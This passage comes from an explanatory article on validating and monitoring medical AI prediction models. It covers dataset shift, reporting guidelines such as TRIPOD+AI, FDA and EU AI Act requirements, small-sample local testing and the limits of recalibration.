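- **Behaviour.** After a change in American billing codes, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while the recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had probably started to record milder cases.

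The committee's job is to find out about planned changes in advance, check whether the model's inputs still mean the same thing, and retest the model if they don't. For example, a ward nurse might know that staff have started to X-ray more patients in bed, which could affect a pneumonia model even if the database doesn't record the patient's position.

Reports from staff can't replace labelled samples. A doctor can recognise an absurd alarm immediately but may never learn about a patient the model missed. In August, ECRI (2026) announced that it had expanded its cross-hospital reporting network to capture and investigate AI errors in patient care. Such a network could connect failures that look isolated at each hospital, but it can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

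### Reporting guidelines

Three guidelines cover much of this procedure. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should report where and when the data came from, who was eligible, how they defined the outcome and how they chose the sample size. They should also describe differences between the development and evaluation data, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients.

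PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging such studies. Reviewers answer questions about the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. They then rate the risk of bias in the evaluation. They separately rate whether the study applies to the patients they care about, because an unbiased study can still be irrelevant to a particular hospital.

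FUTURE-AI (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole life of a medical AI system. Its recommendations include evaluation at several sites, evidence of local validity, tests against realistic variation in the data, and regular audits after deployment.

These documents make weak evaluations easier to spot, but a study can follow TRIPOD+AI completely and still describe a model that relies on the scanner. The guideline helps readers notice that two hospitals had very different prevalences, but someone still has to calculate how much of the score that difference could explain.

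### What American and European regulators require

In the United States, the FDA's specific advice on representative data and monitoring is not binding. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, is marked "Not for Implementation". According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers should test their products across representative populations, address bias early and monitor for drift after release. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations. Binding duties come from general device law, which requires manufacturers, for example, to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products.

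The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a company can get changes to an AI device, such as retraining, authorised in advance. This makes it easier to update a model when the data shift, if the company planned for that kind of update.

The FDA is also working on monitoring. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI had been looking for hospitals to help develop the method, so the project is at an early stage and does not impose a duty on hospitals.

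Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose, and to take account of the setting where people will use it. Users must monitor the system, and Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life.

The main high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The Council of the EU's official statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The law took effect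 on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. These contain the definition of a high-risk system, the data rules and the duties of users. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it presumably has little to apply to until the definition is in force. In the meantime, makers of medical AI in Europe still have to evaluate and monitor their products under the older Medical Device Regulation.

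The amending law makes one change that should help hospitals sooner. It lets organisations that use high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, if the processing is strictly necessary and they follow the same safeguards as providers. The AI Act already allowed providers to do this. A hospital that wants to compare error rates between ethnic groups therefore has a clearer legal basis for doing so.

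### Objections to local testing

One external validation can't show whether a model works everywhere. The AUC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in the same network, so a test at any one of them would have been a poor guide to performance at some of the others. But a hospital only needs to know whether the model works there now, which it can check with a local test and keep checking through monitoring.

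A small hospital with 5,000 relevant X-rays a year and a prevalence of 1% sees 50 positive cases a year, so it would need almost three years to collect 140. It can still check for a serious failure with 20. Suppose the hospital expects a sensitivity of 90% and would reject a model with 60%. If it accepts the model only when the model detects at least 16 of the 20 cases, it will wrongly reject a model with 90% sensitivity about 4% of the time and wrongly accept one with 60% about 5% of the time. Finding 20 positive cases takes about 2,000 unselected patients, or five months.

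Several small hospitals with similar patients and equipment could also pool their results, as long as they report each site separately. It seems reasonable for the seller to pay for such studies, since it can spread the cost over all its customers. If nobody can afford even the small test, the hospital has no good evidence that the model is safe to rely on.

*Recalibration*, which adjusts a model's predicted risks to match local outcomes, may work at one site while hiding a shortcut. In the frailty example, recalibration at the target hospital would correct the predicted risk for patients with a faint patch from 74% to 26%, and the model would then look sound. But one in ten of these patients is frail and has a risk of 80%. If doctors used the model to treat only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, they would no longer treat these frail patients. The correction would also become wrong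 if the hospital opened a ward for elderly patients.

Recalibration is still worthwhile, since a prediction of 26% is much better than one of 74%. But it changes only the level of the predictions and can't separate patients whom the model treats as identical. After recalibrating, the hospital should check calibration for each department, scanner and type of X-ray. In this case, comparing bedside and standing X-rays would probably expose the problem, because staff X-ray most frail patients in bed.
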